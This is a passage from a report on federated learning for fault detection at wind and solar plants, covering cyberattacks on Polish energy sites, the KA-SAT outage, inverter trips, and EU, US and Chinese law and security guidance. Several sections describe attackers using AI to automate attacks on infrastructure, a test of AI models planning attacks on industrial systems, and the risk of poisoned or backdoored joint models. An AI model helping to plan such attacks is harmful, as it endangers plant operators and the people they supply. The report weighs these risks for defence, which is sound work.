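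### What the attackers stole

Theft of information played a part in the attacks. Intruders had been inside the large heat and power plant's network as early as March 2025, though CERT Polska could not fully confirm that they were the December attackers. They stole passwords and looked for machines with "scada" in their names. The December attackers also took emails and files from cloud accounts, and were particularly interested in SCADA systems, upgrades to industrial networks and technical work.

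This material shows how a control system is built and who can log in to it. A year of bearing temperatures would have been far less useful to the attackers, and anyone can try a factory password without it. Maintenance notes are a borderline case because they count as operation data but may name devices, software versions and contractors. Federated learning would keep such notes out of a joint training store but would not remove them from the email and file-sharing accounts that these attackers searched.

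Local storage also has a drawback in a destructive attack. A farm that had kept the only copy of its records on one of the wiped computers could have lost years of training data. In a federation, the coordinator would still have the joint model, but couldn't restore the farm's records from it.

A federated training link would not necessarily have made it easier for the attackers to get in. The client can open an outgoing connection to the coordinator, so it doesn't need a login page on the internet like the one every Polish site had. But someone has to update and repair the client, and if they do this remotely, the plant gains another access point of the kind these attackers used.

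### From a wind farm into a power plant

In January, the Polish government (2026) said that the attacks had targeted two heat and power plants but had caused no blackout or other negative consequences. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August, reports, however, that the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system at the second plant. The plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people, who would have noticed the disruption if its operators had not reacted quickly.

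The attackers had come in through a wind farm:

1. They entered the farm's network through its remote-access device.
2. From there they reached a cellular router, which connected the substation to a private mobile network run by the grid company.
3. That network allowed any device to contact any other. The attackers searched it and found a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its factory password.
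4. The controller was also connected to the plant's own control network. The attackers explored this network for a week and then stopped the machines.

CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that took such a route. It surveyed organisations with similar networks and found that this open configuration was common in Poland. It believes the same is true in other countries.

The plant's staff first blamed contractors, because maintenance was under way, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew what had happened at other sites that day. As in the earlier simulations, an attack was mistaken for a fault and then identified using information from other sites.

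The plant operators erased the logs when they reset the controllers to get the plant running again, and the attackers wrecked the controller they had come through. So investigators reconstructed the attackers' route partly from the mobile network operator's logs.

This incident is the most relevant of these to federated learning, because a federation also connects sites with different owners. That connection can be a security risk even if it is described as private. If each client can reach only the coordinator, and the coordinator accepts only model updates, an intruder at one farm can't easily reach another. The solar methods without a coordinator would need a relay or strict limits on what the plants can send one another.

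The client's position in the plant's network matters just as much. The controller in step 4 became a bridge because it was connected to both the mobile network and the plant's control network. A training computer connected to both the SCADA system and the federation could become the same kind of bridge. It only needs to read measurements, and a one-way connection from the SCADA system would allow that while preventing it from sending commands.

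### One satellite network and 5,800 turbines

On 24 February 2022, a cyberattack on the KA-SAT satellite network cut the German turbine maker Enercon's link to 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. Fortune (2022) quotes the company as saying that the link failed at almost exactly the time Russian troops invaded Ukraine. Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022) reports that about 30,000 terminals across Europe lost service.

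The turbines kept running in automatic mode. Enercon said in a statement carried by Evwind that only the communication channel to its service teams had failed. Power Technology reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency expected no effect on grid stability because the network operators had other means of communication.

Repairs took much longer than the attack. After 26 days, Enercon had reconnected 677 wind farms and had 618 left to reconnect, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. Reconnecting more than 95% of the turbines took 54 days, until 19 April.

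This outage did not involve stolen operation data, and keeping data local would not have prevented it, but local fault detection could have helped. When the link fails, a model in a distant data centre gets no new readings, while one at the wind farm can keep checking the bearings. Its alarm would still need a second route to the service team, such as a mobile connection. The SCADA system in Italy and Romania gave at most two months' warning, and losing contact for 54 days could use up nearly all of that time.

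Federated training would have lost thousands of clients at once. The farms could have kept using their last joint model, but any further training would have relied on the turbines still connected. If those were mostly of a different type or in a different climate, the joint model would have shifted towards fitting them. The training link would probably have used the same satellite network, so it would not have given the attackers a new way in or served as a backup for the operators.

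### Attacks on manufacturers and service firms

An attack on one supplier can affect the farms of many owners. The Danish turbine maker Vestas reported a cyberattack in November 2021 (S&P Global, 2021). It said the attackers had taken data from its internal systems, but that it had found no sign that they had affected customers' operations. In April 2022, attackers hit the IT systems of the service firm Deutsche Windtechnik, according to Taylor Wessing (2022). The company disconnected its remote monitoring as a precaution and restored it within days. Nordex, another turbine maker, had also cut remote access to turbines after an attack about two weeks earlier.

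None of these companies reported that attackers had used operation data to reach a turbine. Even so, the Vestas case best supports keeping data local, because a single break-in at a manufacturer could expose the condition data of hundreds of owners. If the owners kept that data and sent only model updates, the thief would learn only what can be inferred from those updates.

Federated learning would create another shared supplier, the coordinator. An intruder there could alter the joint model that every client downloads. This would be easier than poisoning the model through one client's updates, because robust averaging can't protect against someone who controls the result. Clients could test each new model before using it and keep the previous version in case the coordinator had to disconnect.

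Attacks that hit many organisations at once seem to be getting more common. In *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger counted 211 cyber operations against EU targets in 2024 and 179 in 2025. The number of targets rose from 357 to 388, so the average number of targets per operation rose from 1.7 to 2.2. These figures cover all sectors. For energy, DIVD's *Dutch energy sector, we have a cloud problem* warns that systems controlling many devices from one place attract attackers who want to disrupt the grid.

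### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

Attackers now use AI for much of the work that once required specialists. An FBI notice dated 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes largely automated campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.) The notice doesn't single out energy. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, including some on critical infrastructure.

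The FBI warns that these attacks quickly combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain control of a system. The attackers in Poland got from the wind farm to the power plant by combining three such mistakes: an exposed login, an open private network and a factory password. They began searching the private network 11 days before they stopped the turbine. Automated tools might leave defenders less time.

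Zorz (2026), in *Thousands of wind and solar park systems sit exposed on the internet*, reports that the security company Modat and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre found 8,547 systems exposed to the internet at European wind and solar sites, and that the real number is higher. An attacker can't necessarily take over an exposed system, but Modat's *To See the Wind and the Sun* describes much of this infrastructure as easy to find and access.

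US agencies warned in August about AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens industrial controllers, the same brand as those the attackers stopped at the Polish power plant. The agencies considered the activity reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). Some of the scripts looked like legitimate monitoring tools. This complicates federated learning, because its client is a monitoring tool that reads many measurements and regularly contacts an outside server. Plant staff would need to know exactly what the client's normal traffic looks like to notice an imitation.

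The security company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of them produced a working plan in roughly 90% of attempts, while the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, did so in 36.2%. Frenos sells security testing, so it has an interest in alarming results. The models also received information about the targets and only had to plan the attacks, not carry them out.

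The test still suggests that device lists and network plans most need protection, because a model given both may be able to work out the steps of an attack. Temperature records help an attacker much less, although AI makes it easier to search a large stolen archive for something useful, such as the times when a site is usually in manual operation.

AI tools don't always make an attack better. A language model probably wrote part of the program that destroyed files at the Polish manufacturing company. CERT Polska found that the program's method, apparently chosen for speed, was slower than overwriting the files completely.

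Attackers can shut down power plants with or without AI. Zorz (2026) reports in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* that suspected Iranian hackers shut down a British plant for four days. No public report appears to describe an AI-run attack that stopped a wind or solar farm.

### Solar plants that tripped together

In August 2016, a wildfire in Southern California caused short circuits on several transmission lines. One of them cut the output of solar plants by nearly 1,200 megawatts, although nothing was wrong with the panels. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, attributed about 700 megawatts of the loss to inverters that had miscalculated the grid's frequency. The short circuit had briefly distorted the voltage, so the inverters calculated a frequency far below normal and disconnected immediately,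 even though the true frequency had barely changed. Most of the remaining loss came from inverters set to pause output when the voltage fell too low.

NERC's reports describe several more events like this:

| Event | Solar output lost | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| California, August 2016 | about 1,200 MW | Misread frequency, pauses at low voltage |
| California, October 2017 | about 900 MW | Pauses at low voltage, trips on brief overvoltage |
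| Texas, May 2021 | about 1,100 MW | Several kinds of inverter trips and control problems |
| Texas, June 2022 | about 1,700 MW | Several kinds of inverter trips and control problems |

In the 2021 event, some of the plants were up to 200 miles from the short circuit. In 2022, conventional power plants also tripped, which raised the total loss to about 2,500 megawatts. The 5,800 Enercon turbines had several times that capacity, but they lost only communication.

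After the 2016 event, the manufacturer added a delay so that a momentary misreading would no longer disconnect the inverters. NERC found no trips of this type in the 2017 event. One correction had fixed many plants, but the inverters still shared other problems.

None of these events required an attacker, and keeping operation data local would not have prevented them. Sharing data helped explain them, because investigators had to compare records from many plants to see that the same thing had gone wrong. An attacker might try to exploit such common behaviour. DW's *Is EU solar energy at risk from a Chinese cyber threat?* (2026) notes that China supplies 61% of Europe's imported inverters. Experts think a Europe-wide blackout through these inverters is unlikely, but that someone could use them to disrupt power in particular regions.

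### One faulty model across a fleet

A joint fault-detection model could fail in a similar way. All turbines would have nearly the same model, and a cold spell could give them all inputs that were absent from its training data. The model might then predict bearing temperatures that were too low and raise an alarm at every turbine.

If errors are independent, the 1,000 turbines in the earlier example, with a 1% weekly false-alarm rate, produce about ten false alarms a week and rarely more than 20. If all errors have the same cause, staff might get none for 99 weeks and then 1,000 in one week. The average rate is the same in both cases, so a study that reports only the average would not show the difference.

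The inverters are a poor comparison if the model only advises people, because they disconnected within a fraction of a second, before anyone could step in. A thousand simultaneous alarms would not stop any turbines, and staff would soon suspect the model, since a thousand bearings don't wear out in the same week. Staff would lose time and some trust in the model, and they might overlook the ten or so turbines that do have a developing fault.

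If alarms could stop turbines automatically, they could cause a loss comparable to the two events in Texas. A thousand 3-megawatt turbines running at half power produce 1,500 megawatts. The turbines would probably stop over minutes or hours as the cold spread, giving the grid operator more time to respond. The result would be nearly the same if control-room staff stopped every turbine that had an alarm without checking. Limiting how many turbines can stop before someone examines the model would reduce this danger.

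A shared model can also miss the same fault at every site. Missed bearing wear would hardly threaten the grid, because the bearings would fail at different times over months or years. But if the training data for a shared icing classifier lacks a certain kind of ice, the classifier could miss that ice at every farm in the same storm, and many turbines might keep turning with ice on their blades.

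These risks don't depend on where the training data is stored. A manufacturer that trains one model on pooled data and installs it in all its turbines faces them too. Models that each farm trains alone make more varied mistakes, and fine-tuning a joint model at each farm restores some of that variety. An operator can also try a new joint model on a few turbines first, although a summer trial won't reveal an error that appears only in severe cold.

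## What laws and security guidance require

No general EU or US rule requires wind and solar operators to keep temperature or vibration records on site. Binding rules do require many of them to manage security risks, report incidents and protect information about their control systems. The most specific advice on where to keep AI training data comes from security agencies and is voluntary.

### Privacy, trade secrets and grid security

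Operators give several reasons for keeping data local, and different laws cover them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about identifiable people. This includes maintenance notes that name a technician and usually a household's solar output, but not bearing temperatures. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data and restricts transfers out of the European Economic Area, but it doesn't require local storage.

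Model updates can still fall under these rules. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't necessarily anonymous. The membership tests by Johansson and colleagues on household electricity models illustrate the problem.

Turbine data is more likely to be a trade secret. An EU directive from 2016 protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder can sue anyone who steals or misuses it, but can also share it under a confidentiality agreement.

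The NIS2 Directive covers infrastructure security, and EU countries had to turn it into national law by 17 October 2024. Energy companies within its scope must manage the risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. NIS2 doesn't require companies to keep operation data in a particular place, but it requires them to manage backups, so a farm that keeps its only copy of important records on one local computer may not comply. In a federation, each operator would also have to assess the coordinator as a supplier.

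The EU's network code on cybersecurity, in force since June 2024, adds duties for companies whose failure could disturb electricity flows between countries. National authorities identify these companies by their potential impact. The companies must assess their risks and apply common security controls, and those in the "critical-impact" group must meet stricter ones. This code, too, regulates how companies protect their systems but does not require them to keep turbine readings at the turbine.

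### Grid information in the US and China

In the US, NERC's mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards include CIP-011, which requires companies to protect information that someone could use to break into or otherwise threaten the bulk grid's control systems. This can include a network diagram or a list of device addresses, and might include maintenance notes that describe how to reach a controller. It normally wouldn't include a year of bearing temperatures.

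Even protected information may leave the site. Revised CIP standards, in effect since January 2024, make it easier for companies to store it in the cloud, as long as they control who can read it. US law therefore gives its strictest protection to the kind of material that the attackers in Poland looked for, and it does so through access controls.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure to store "important data" collected in mainland China on the mainland, and to pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. The farms in Yunnan, Jiangsu and Shanghai that Wang and colleagues studied could pool their records in one data centre in mainland China without breaking this localisation rule.

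A federation between Chinese and European farms would be harder. China's Data Security Law defines data broadly enough to include model parameters, and whether they count as "important data" depends on official catalogues and notices. Federated learning would reduce the amount of data crossing the border, but might not avoid the security assessment required for exporting important data.

China also regulates the network inside the plant. Rules on power monitoring systems, in force since January 2025, require one-way isolation between the control network and the company's management network. Western security agencies recommend a similar arrangement for AI but do not require it.

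### An owner's right to turbine data

The EU's Data Act weakens the claim that operators can't get data from their own machines. Since 12 September 2025, the user of a connected product, including an owner or lessee, has had a right to the data it generates. Wind turbines and internet-connected inverters count as connected products. The manufacturer must provide readily available data free of charge, at the same quality it has itself, and continuously where relevant and technically feasible. For products that enter the market after 12 September 2026, manufacturers must also build in direct access where possible.

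The survey in which only one of twelve makers of condition-monitoring hardware gave turbine owners full access dates from 2021. The law now favours the owners, though the right has limits:

- It covers raw and pre-processed data, but not conclusions that the manufacturer has derived from the data, such as a fault score.
- The manufacturer can insist on measures to protect trade secrets. In exceptional cases it can refuse access, if it shows that disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage.
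- The contract can restrict access if sharing would undermine legal security requirements and seriously endanger people.

This right makes federated learning easier, but it also makes pooled training easier. An owner with its own data can join a federation as a client without needing the manufacturer to run it. The owner can also tell the manufacturer to send the data to a third party, such as a service firm or a trusted pool like WInD-Pool. The manufacturer may use non-personal data from the turbine only under a contract with the user, which gives owners some leverage over a manufacturer that wants to train its own fleet-wide model.

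The Data Act gives no owner a right to a competitor's records, so it doesn't solve the shortage of fault examples.

### Official advice on operation data

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the closest thing to official support for keeping data local. Nine agencies from seven countries, including Australia, Germany and the UK, jointly published it on 3 December 2025. They warn that centralising operation data creates its own risk, because attackers can use the data to plan attacks with more targeted physical effects.

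They advise operators to find out where their training data is, keep it within the organisation's control, and check how AI vendors use it, especially through remote, cloud or offshore access. Control depends on more than location, so a company's own data centre hundreds of kilometres from the turbines would meet this advice, but a computer at the wind farm might not if a vendor can log in to it freely.

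CISA and its partners also say that network diagrams, device inventories and control logic have "enduring value" and are highly valuable to attackers. Measurements such as temperature and voltage are shorter-lived, but can reveal what a company is doing. They warn that a model trained on such measurements may retain them in statistical form for longer.

That warning applies to federated learning as much as to pooled training. A temperature reading that mattered for only one afternoon could leave traces in a jointly trained model that competitors keep for years. The guidance therefore supports avoiding a central data store, but gives no reason to treat model updates as harmless.

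CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published with other US departments on 29 April, puts less emphasis on protecting individual readings. Zero trust means that no user or device gets access merely because it is already inside the network. The guidance describes frequent updates of process values as often less sensitive than the addresses and commands in a message, and not worth encrypting on weak hardware. The two documents don't contradict each other, because an archive of readings can reveal more than any single one. The guidance advises encrypting data once it crosses the edge of the control network, which would include model updates.

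### Getting the joint model back in

Both documents favour outward data flows. CISA and its partners prefer that the plant push out the features or summaries an AI system needs, without giving that system standing access to the control network. They recommend one-way transfer for data that has to reach business networks. CISA also lists data diodes, whose hardware lets data through in only one direction.

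A model update going out fits this pattern well. The joint model coming back does not, and federated averaging needs it to come back every round. The simplest solution is to train outside the control network:

1. The SCADA system pushes readings through a one-way link to a separate server that the operator controls.
2. The federated client trains on that server and sends its updates to the coordinator.
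3. The client fetches the new joint model and checks its digital signature.
4. The finished model runs on the same server, using the pushed readings, and sends its alarms to staff.

Nothing is sent back to the control network, and a purely advisory model can work without that. However, a copy of the operation data sits on an externally connected server, where it is more exposed than in the control network. In this arrangement, "the data stays local" means that it stays within the company.

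Some operators may want the model inside the control network, perhaps because it uses fast vibration signals that they don't want to copy. They should then treat the joint model like any other incoming software. For security software updates, CISA recommends a staging server that downloads the updates and passes them on, so that the protected machines never connect to the vendor directly. Operators could use the same kind of server to deliver a joint model.

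Changes inside the control network should also go through formal change management. The zero-trust guidance lists five reviews (engineering, safety, physical limits of the equipment, operations and maintenance) and a full backup before and after each change. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained their federated turbine classifier for 50 rounds. Reviewing the model after every round would take 250 reviews, compared with five if operators trained it outside the control network and brought in only the finished model.

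A valid signature confirms who sent a model and that nobody altered it in transit, but the model could still contain a backdoor, because a coordinator would sign poisoned and clean models alike.

### Oversight, testing and fallback

The agencies stress that humans remain responsible for physical safety. They say that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, and they advise limiting how much any AI can actively control equipment without a human in the loop. Most of their other advice applies to a joint fault model with small changes.

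| Advice | Applied to a joint fault model |
|---|---|
| Keep a human in the loop | Staff check an alarm before they stop a turbine |
| Compare false alarms with how common real faults are | Each site works out what share of alarms would be false at its own fault rate |
| Test outside production first | Each site runs a new joint model on its own records before relying on it |
| Set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems | If errors grow, the site returns to fixed temperature alarms |
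| Log inputs and outputs | The site records which version of the joint model raised each alarm |

Testing by the coordinator alone would not be enough, because a good fleet average can hide poor results at one farm, as it did at Penmanshiel. CISA and its partners describe testing first on simple systems, then on realistic ones with real hardware, before moving to production. They also warn against exposing production data in test environments, so a test server that holds real turbine records needs the same protection as the system they came from.

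Having a fallback matters more in a federation because the coordinator can become unavailable. The agencies suggest asking vendors whether their AI can run on site without continuous internet access. They also want operators to be able to switch AI features off.

Their worked example is a fictional plan to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The plan counts as a success if downtime falls by 25% and maintenance costs fall by 15%, and false alarms must be rare. These criteria are useful because they measure results at the plant rather than prediction error. No federated wind or solar project appears to have reported results against similar criteria. The only risk the example lists is replacing equipment too early, though missing a failure is at least as important.

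The agencies advise operators to first ask whether an established method would meet their needs. If one company owns all the turbines, the methods considered should include ordinary training on pooled data.

### When a fault detector counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act is binding and classes AI systems used as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. The duties for these systems have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For safety components of products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

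The same regulation rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems meant solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation have no safety function.

"Property" could be read broadly, since a broken gearbox is damaged property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, take a narrower view. However, the Commission notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also came out two months before the new definition became law.

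Most of the examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page suggest that advisory fault detectors fall outside the high-risk category. The page excludes a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines because the tool doesn't control safety functions and the existing safety systems work independently. It also excludes a tool that warns a grid control centre of likely outages and leaves the response to the operator.

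Other parts of the draft support the opposite reading. Anomaly detection that supports decisions on critical grid functions, such as shutdown procedures, is high-risk, while anomaly detection that a human operator checks to "enrich the decision-making process" is not. The boundary between the two is unclear. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six safety functions from the draft. One is detecting maintenance needs that may directly compromise physical integrity if left unaddressed. This could describe a model that finds cracks in blades.

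According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement doesn't affect classification under the draft because it doesn't change what the system is for, so calling a system "advisory" doesn't settle its classification either. The classifications below are inferences from the definition and the draft examples, not official rulings.

| System | Does it have a safety function? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
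| Gearbox temperature model that alerts maintenance staff | Probably not | The trip limit works without it |
| Icing model that stops a turbine to protect people from thrown ice | Probably yes | Its purpose is to prevent injury |
| Detector for solar short circuits in weak sunlight, sold as fire protection | Probably yes | The fuse may not melt in weak light |
| Detector used only to find cyberattacks | No | The draft excludes pure cybersecurity tools |

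Under the draft, McCann FitzGerald explain, a system falls into the electricity category only if it has a safety function and the company using it is a "critical entity", meaning one that its government has named under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same joint model could therefore be high-risk at one client and not at another. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to name critical entities. These companies needn't tell an AI supplier that they are on the list, but they can demand a compliant system in their procurement documents.

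The European Union has moved the detailed requirements for AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add matching rules there, to apply by 2 August 2028. Because turbines are machinery, a safety model built into one could fall under those rules even if the turbine's owner isn't a critical entity.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether another round of joint training counts as such a change. If it does, a federation that updates its model every month would lose the exemption almost immediately.

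### What a high-risk system would have to show

A high-risk system needs risk management, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and evidence of suitable accuracy and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoning where appropriate. For critical infrastructure, the provider normally checks compliance without an outside assessor. The provider is the party that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. In a federation, the provider would probably be the coordinator or a company the members set up.

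The duty on training data is hard to meet in federated learning because the provider must examine whether the data is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, but never sees it. Each client would have to run agreed checks and report the results, such as the share of missing values, the seasons covered and the number of confirmed faults by type. These reports would reveal some information about the client's site.

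Authorities that supervise high-risk systems can require access to the training, validation and test data even when it stays local, if necessary through a remote connection. A coordinator can't hand over records it has never held, so its contracts with the clients would have to guarantee that access and set how long each client must keep the data. Otherwise, part of the evidence could become unavailable when a client leaves the federation.

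### Rules that leave small plants out

Whether most of these laws apply depends on a company's size or importance. NIS2 generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and either annual sales or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting parent and partner companies where relevant. An independent solar company would need about 140 megawatts of capacity to reach €10 million in sales, assuming a price of €60 per megawatt-hour and 1,200 full-sun hours a year. Governments can still include a smaller company if, for example, it is the only provider of an essential service.

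| Rule | Who is covered |
|---|---|
| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large companies |
| EU network code on cybersecurity | Companies that authorities identify as high-impact or critical-impact |
| AI Act, electricity supply | Designated critical entities, according to the draft guidelines |
| NERC CIP, basic duties | Wind and solar plants above 75 megavolt-amperes that connect at 100 kilovolts or more |
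| NERC CIP-011, information protection | Medium- and high-impact systems, such as control centres that run at least 1,500 megawatts of generation |
| Data Act | Users of any size, though products from small manufacturers are largely exempt |

A single US wind farm rarely reaches the threshold for CIP-011, so the duty to protect grid information falls mainly on large operators' control centres.

In a federation, a client that is exempt from security rules can do as much damage as a regulated one. A solar company with ten employees may have no legal duty to secure its training server, but a false update from that server still enters everyone's model. The attackers in Poland also used weak security at one wind farm to reach a power plant with a different owner. Members can cover exempt clients by writing the same minimum requirements into every client's contract: separate passwords, no direct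 path to the control network, signed models and a duty to report break-ins to the coordinator.

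## The safety case for keeping operation data local

Laws and official guidance set out operators' duties but don't establish whether joint training makes a plant safer. Engineers answer such questions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. For federated learning, they need to test whether training jointly while keeping data local is safer than training alone and whether it is safer than pooling the data, and the two comparisons need different evidence.

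### How a safety case is built

The Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an argument as a connected series of claims that together establish an overall claim. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), engineers draw the argument as a tree with the overall claim at the top. They split each claim into narrower ones until a piece of evidence can directly support each one.

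The table shows the main parts of such a tree for an invented example, a model that warns of weak pitch batteries. These backup batteries turn a turbine's blades out of the wind if grid power fails.

| GSN element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The model reduces the danger from weak pitch batteries |
| Strategy | The way to split a claim | Argue separately about missed faults, false alarms and break-ins |
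| Solution | Evidence | Test results on 30 battery faults kept out of training |
| Context | The setting in which the claim holds | Electric pitch drives; the model only advises staff |
| Assumption | Something taken as true | The turbine also tests its batteries under load every week |

If someone later switches off the weekly load test, the results on the 30 faults remain correct but no longer support the claim.

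Safety engineers call an objection a defeater. The German research institute fortiss defines defeaters as objections that can challenge any part of the tree, including the context and the evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes two workshops on defeaters, with people from the UK defence ministry and experts from the US and Germany.

### AMLAS, a method for machine learning

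Engineers can check ordinary software against a written specification. For a learned model, much of the specification is in the training data. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for this case, AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues introduced in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It has six stages:

1. Define what the model does, where it will work and which dangers it could contribute to.
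2. Turn the safety requirements into numbers that a model can meet or miss.
3. Set requirements for the data and check that the data meets them.
4. Train candidate models, choose one and record the reasons.
5. Test the chosen model on data that its developers have not used.
6. Install it, test it again in place and monitor it.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. In stage 1, they require the model to detect a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, with a false detection in fewer than 1% of frames. The full process yields 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian emergency braking system.

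Stage 3 is awkward for a federation because no single team can examine all the data. Stage 6 is also more work than it looks because it applies to every model update, so a federation that releases a new joint model each month would have to repeat the stage monthly.

### Seven premises and two comparisons

"Safer" here means less injury, less dangerous damage and less disruption to the power supply. A stolen trade secret counts only if it helps someone cause one of these harms. The claim rests on seven premises, but neither comparison needs all of them.

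| Premise | Compared with training alone | Compared with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training detects more faults | Needed | No advantage: pooling offers the same examples |
| Earlier detection prevents harm | Needed | No difference |
| A central data store adds a serious danger | Irrelevant: neither has one | Needed |
| Updates reveal much less than raw data | Needed: training alone reveals nothing | Needed |
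| The training link opens no worse way into plants | Needed: training alone has no such link | Needed, but pooling has a link too |
| A bad joint model can be contained | Needed | No difference: a pooled model is shared too |
| A model can be assured although nobody may inspect all its data | Needed: an operator training alone can inspect everything | Needed |

Federated training gives better fault detection than training alone, but it introduces several new risks. It also avoids the central data store that pooling needs, though it makes the model harder to check.

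### Does joint training prevent harm?

One machine rarely shows every way it can fail. Agarwal, Manjunatha and Palas (2023) make this argument for nuclear power plants in *Scalability of Condition-based Maintenance Using Federated Learning*. The solar experiments showed that solar plants can learn to recognise faults they have never had. Within wind farms, Grataloup and colleagues cut prediction errors by 40%. *Probabilistic Multi-Layer Perceptrons for Wind Farm Condition Monitoring* describes a model that gave early warning of a real turbine failure after it was trained on a whole farm and fine-tuned to one turbine, though the data were pooled and the result covers a single failure.

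Nobody has counted how many real failures a joint model catches that a local model would miss. The joint model can also perform much worse than the local one, as it did at Penmanshiel. An operator can guard against this by running both models and acting on alarms from either. Adding the joint model then can't reduce the number of faults detected, but the operator gets false alarms from both models.

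Whether earlier detection prevents harm depends on the fault. A worn gearbox is expensive but seldom hurts anyone. The rough estimate from operating records was that joint training might prevent two major failures a year among 1,000 turbines, but false alarms send technicians up towers unnecessarily. *Supervised Transfer Learning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Wind Turbines* adds that if a model confuses broken sensors with serious faults, technicians may stop trusting it and dismiss a serious fault as another broken sensor.

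The argument is stronger for faults that stay hidden until a safety function is needed. A weak pitch battery does no harm until the grid connection fails in a storm, and a solar short circuit in weak sunlight may not melt the fuse. An operator should therefore claim a safety benefit for each hazard separately. A model that covers only gearbox wear may still be worth its cost, but the operator can drop the safety claim and show only that the model adds no unacceptable danger.

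### Is a central store more dangerous than model updates?

The danger of storing operation data centrally depends on what the store contains. Maintenance notes that name devices would help an intruder far more than bearing temperatures would, and a shared store can leave out the notes. Security agencies warn that attackers could use centrally stored records to plan attacks, but the attackers in Poland relied on weak passwords and an open network, and competitors have long entrusted failure records to organisations such as SPARTA.

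Some information can still leak when the data stays local. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026), a study of chip inspection, concludes that federated learning alone can't prevent privacy threats. The attack experiments on household electricity data also suggest this, although the attacks worked best when each update came from very few examples.

These two premises partly undermine each other. Leaks from updates and a central store both do little harm if temperature records are nearly useless to an attacker, and both are serious problems if the records are dangerous. Joint training is therefore clearly safer than pooling only if the raw records are dangerous and the updates reveal little of the dangerous information.

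Maintenance notes may meet both conditions. A client can use them to label its faults and then train only on temperatures and voltages. Its updates might still reveal how many faults it has had, but they would contain no device names or network addresses. A pool could get much of the same protection by collecting the labels without the notes.

### New ways in, and models that go wrong

An operator that trains alone needs no connection to a coordinator, so any training link adds some risk. The safety case can hold only if attackers cannot use that link to reach important systems. The arrangement described under official guidance is meant to prevent this by training on a separate server, with a one-way link from the control system. The operator can test the arrangement by giving security testers full control of the training server and asking them to try to reach the control network.

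Federated averaging returns a model every round, instead of once as pooling does. This adds little risk if the models go no further than the separate server, because the extra rounds then give an intruder no direct path to the turbines.

A bad joint model is easier to contain if the plant doesn't depend on it. While trip limits, routine inspections and older alarms remain in place, even a backdoor in the model can do only limited damage. The danger grows if the operator halves inspections to save money after the model has worked well for two years. The safety case should list the inspections it relies on, and the operator should review the case before dropping any of them.

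### Checking data that nobody can see in full

Paterson and colleagues ask four things of training data. Each client can check its own records and report the results.

| Property | Question | What a client can report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do these turbines resemble those that will use the model? | Turbine type, bearing design, rated power |
| Accuracy | Are the readings and fault labels right? | Failed sensor checks; share of faults confirmed by a repair |
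| Balance | Are there enough examples of each fault? | Confirmed faults by type |
| Completeness | Does the data cover all expected conditions? | Hours at each combination of wind speed and temperature |

A federation can't compare raw data side by side, as the Bern researchers did to explain Penmanshiel's failure, but an independent auditor could visit each operator, inspect the records on site and leave without a copy. Comparing sites would be harder than with pooled data, though the auditor could carry summary plots from one site to the next if the operators agreed. This seems the best answer to the objection, but it costs money and someone would have to repeat the visits as records change.

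### Mislabelled faults at one site

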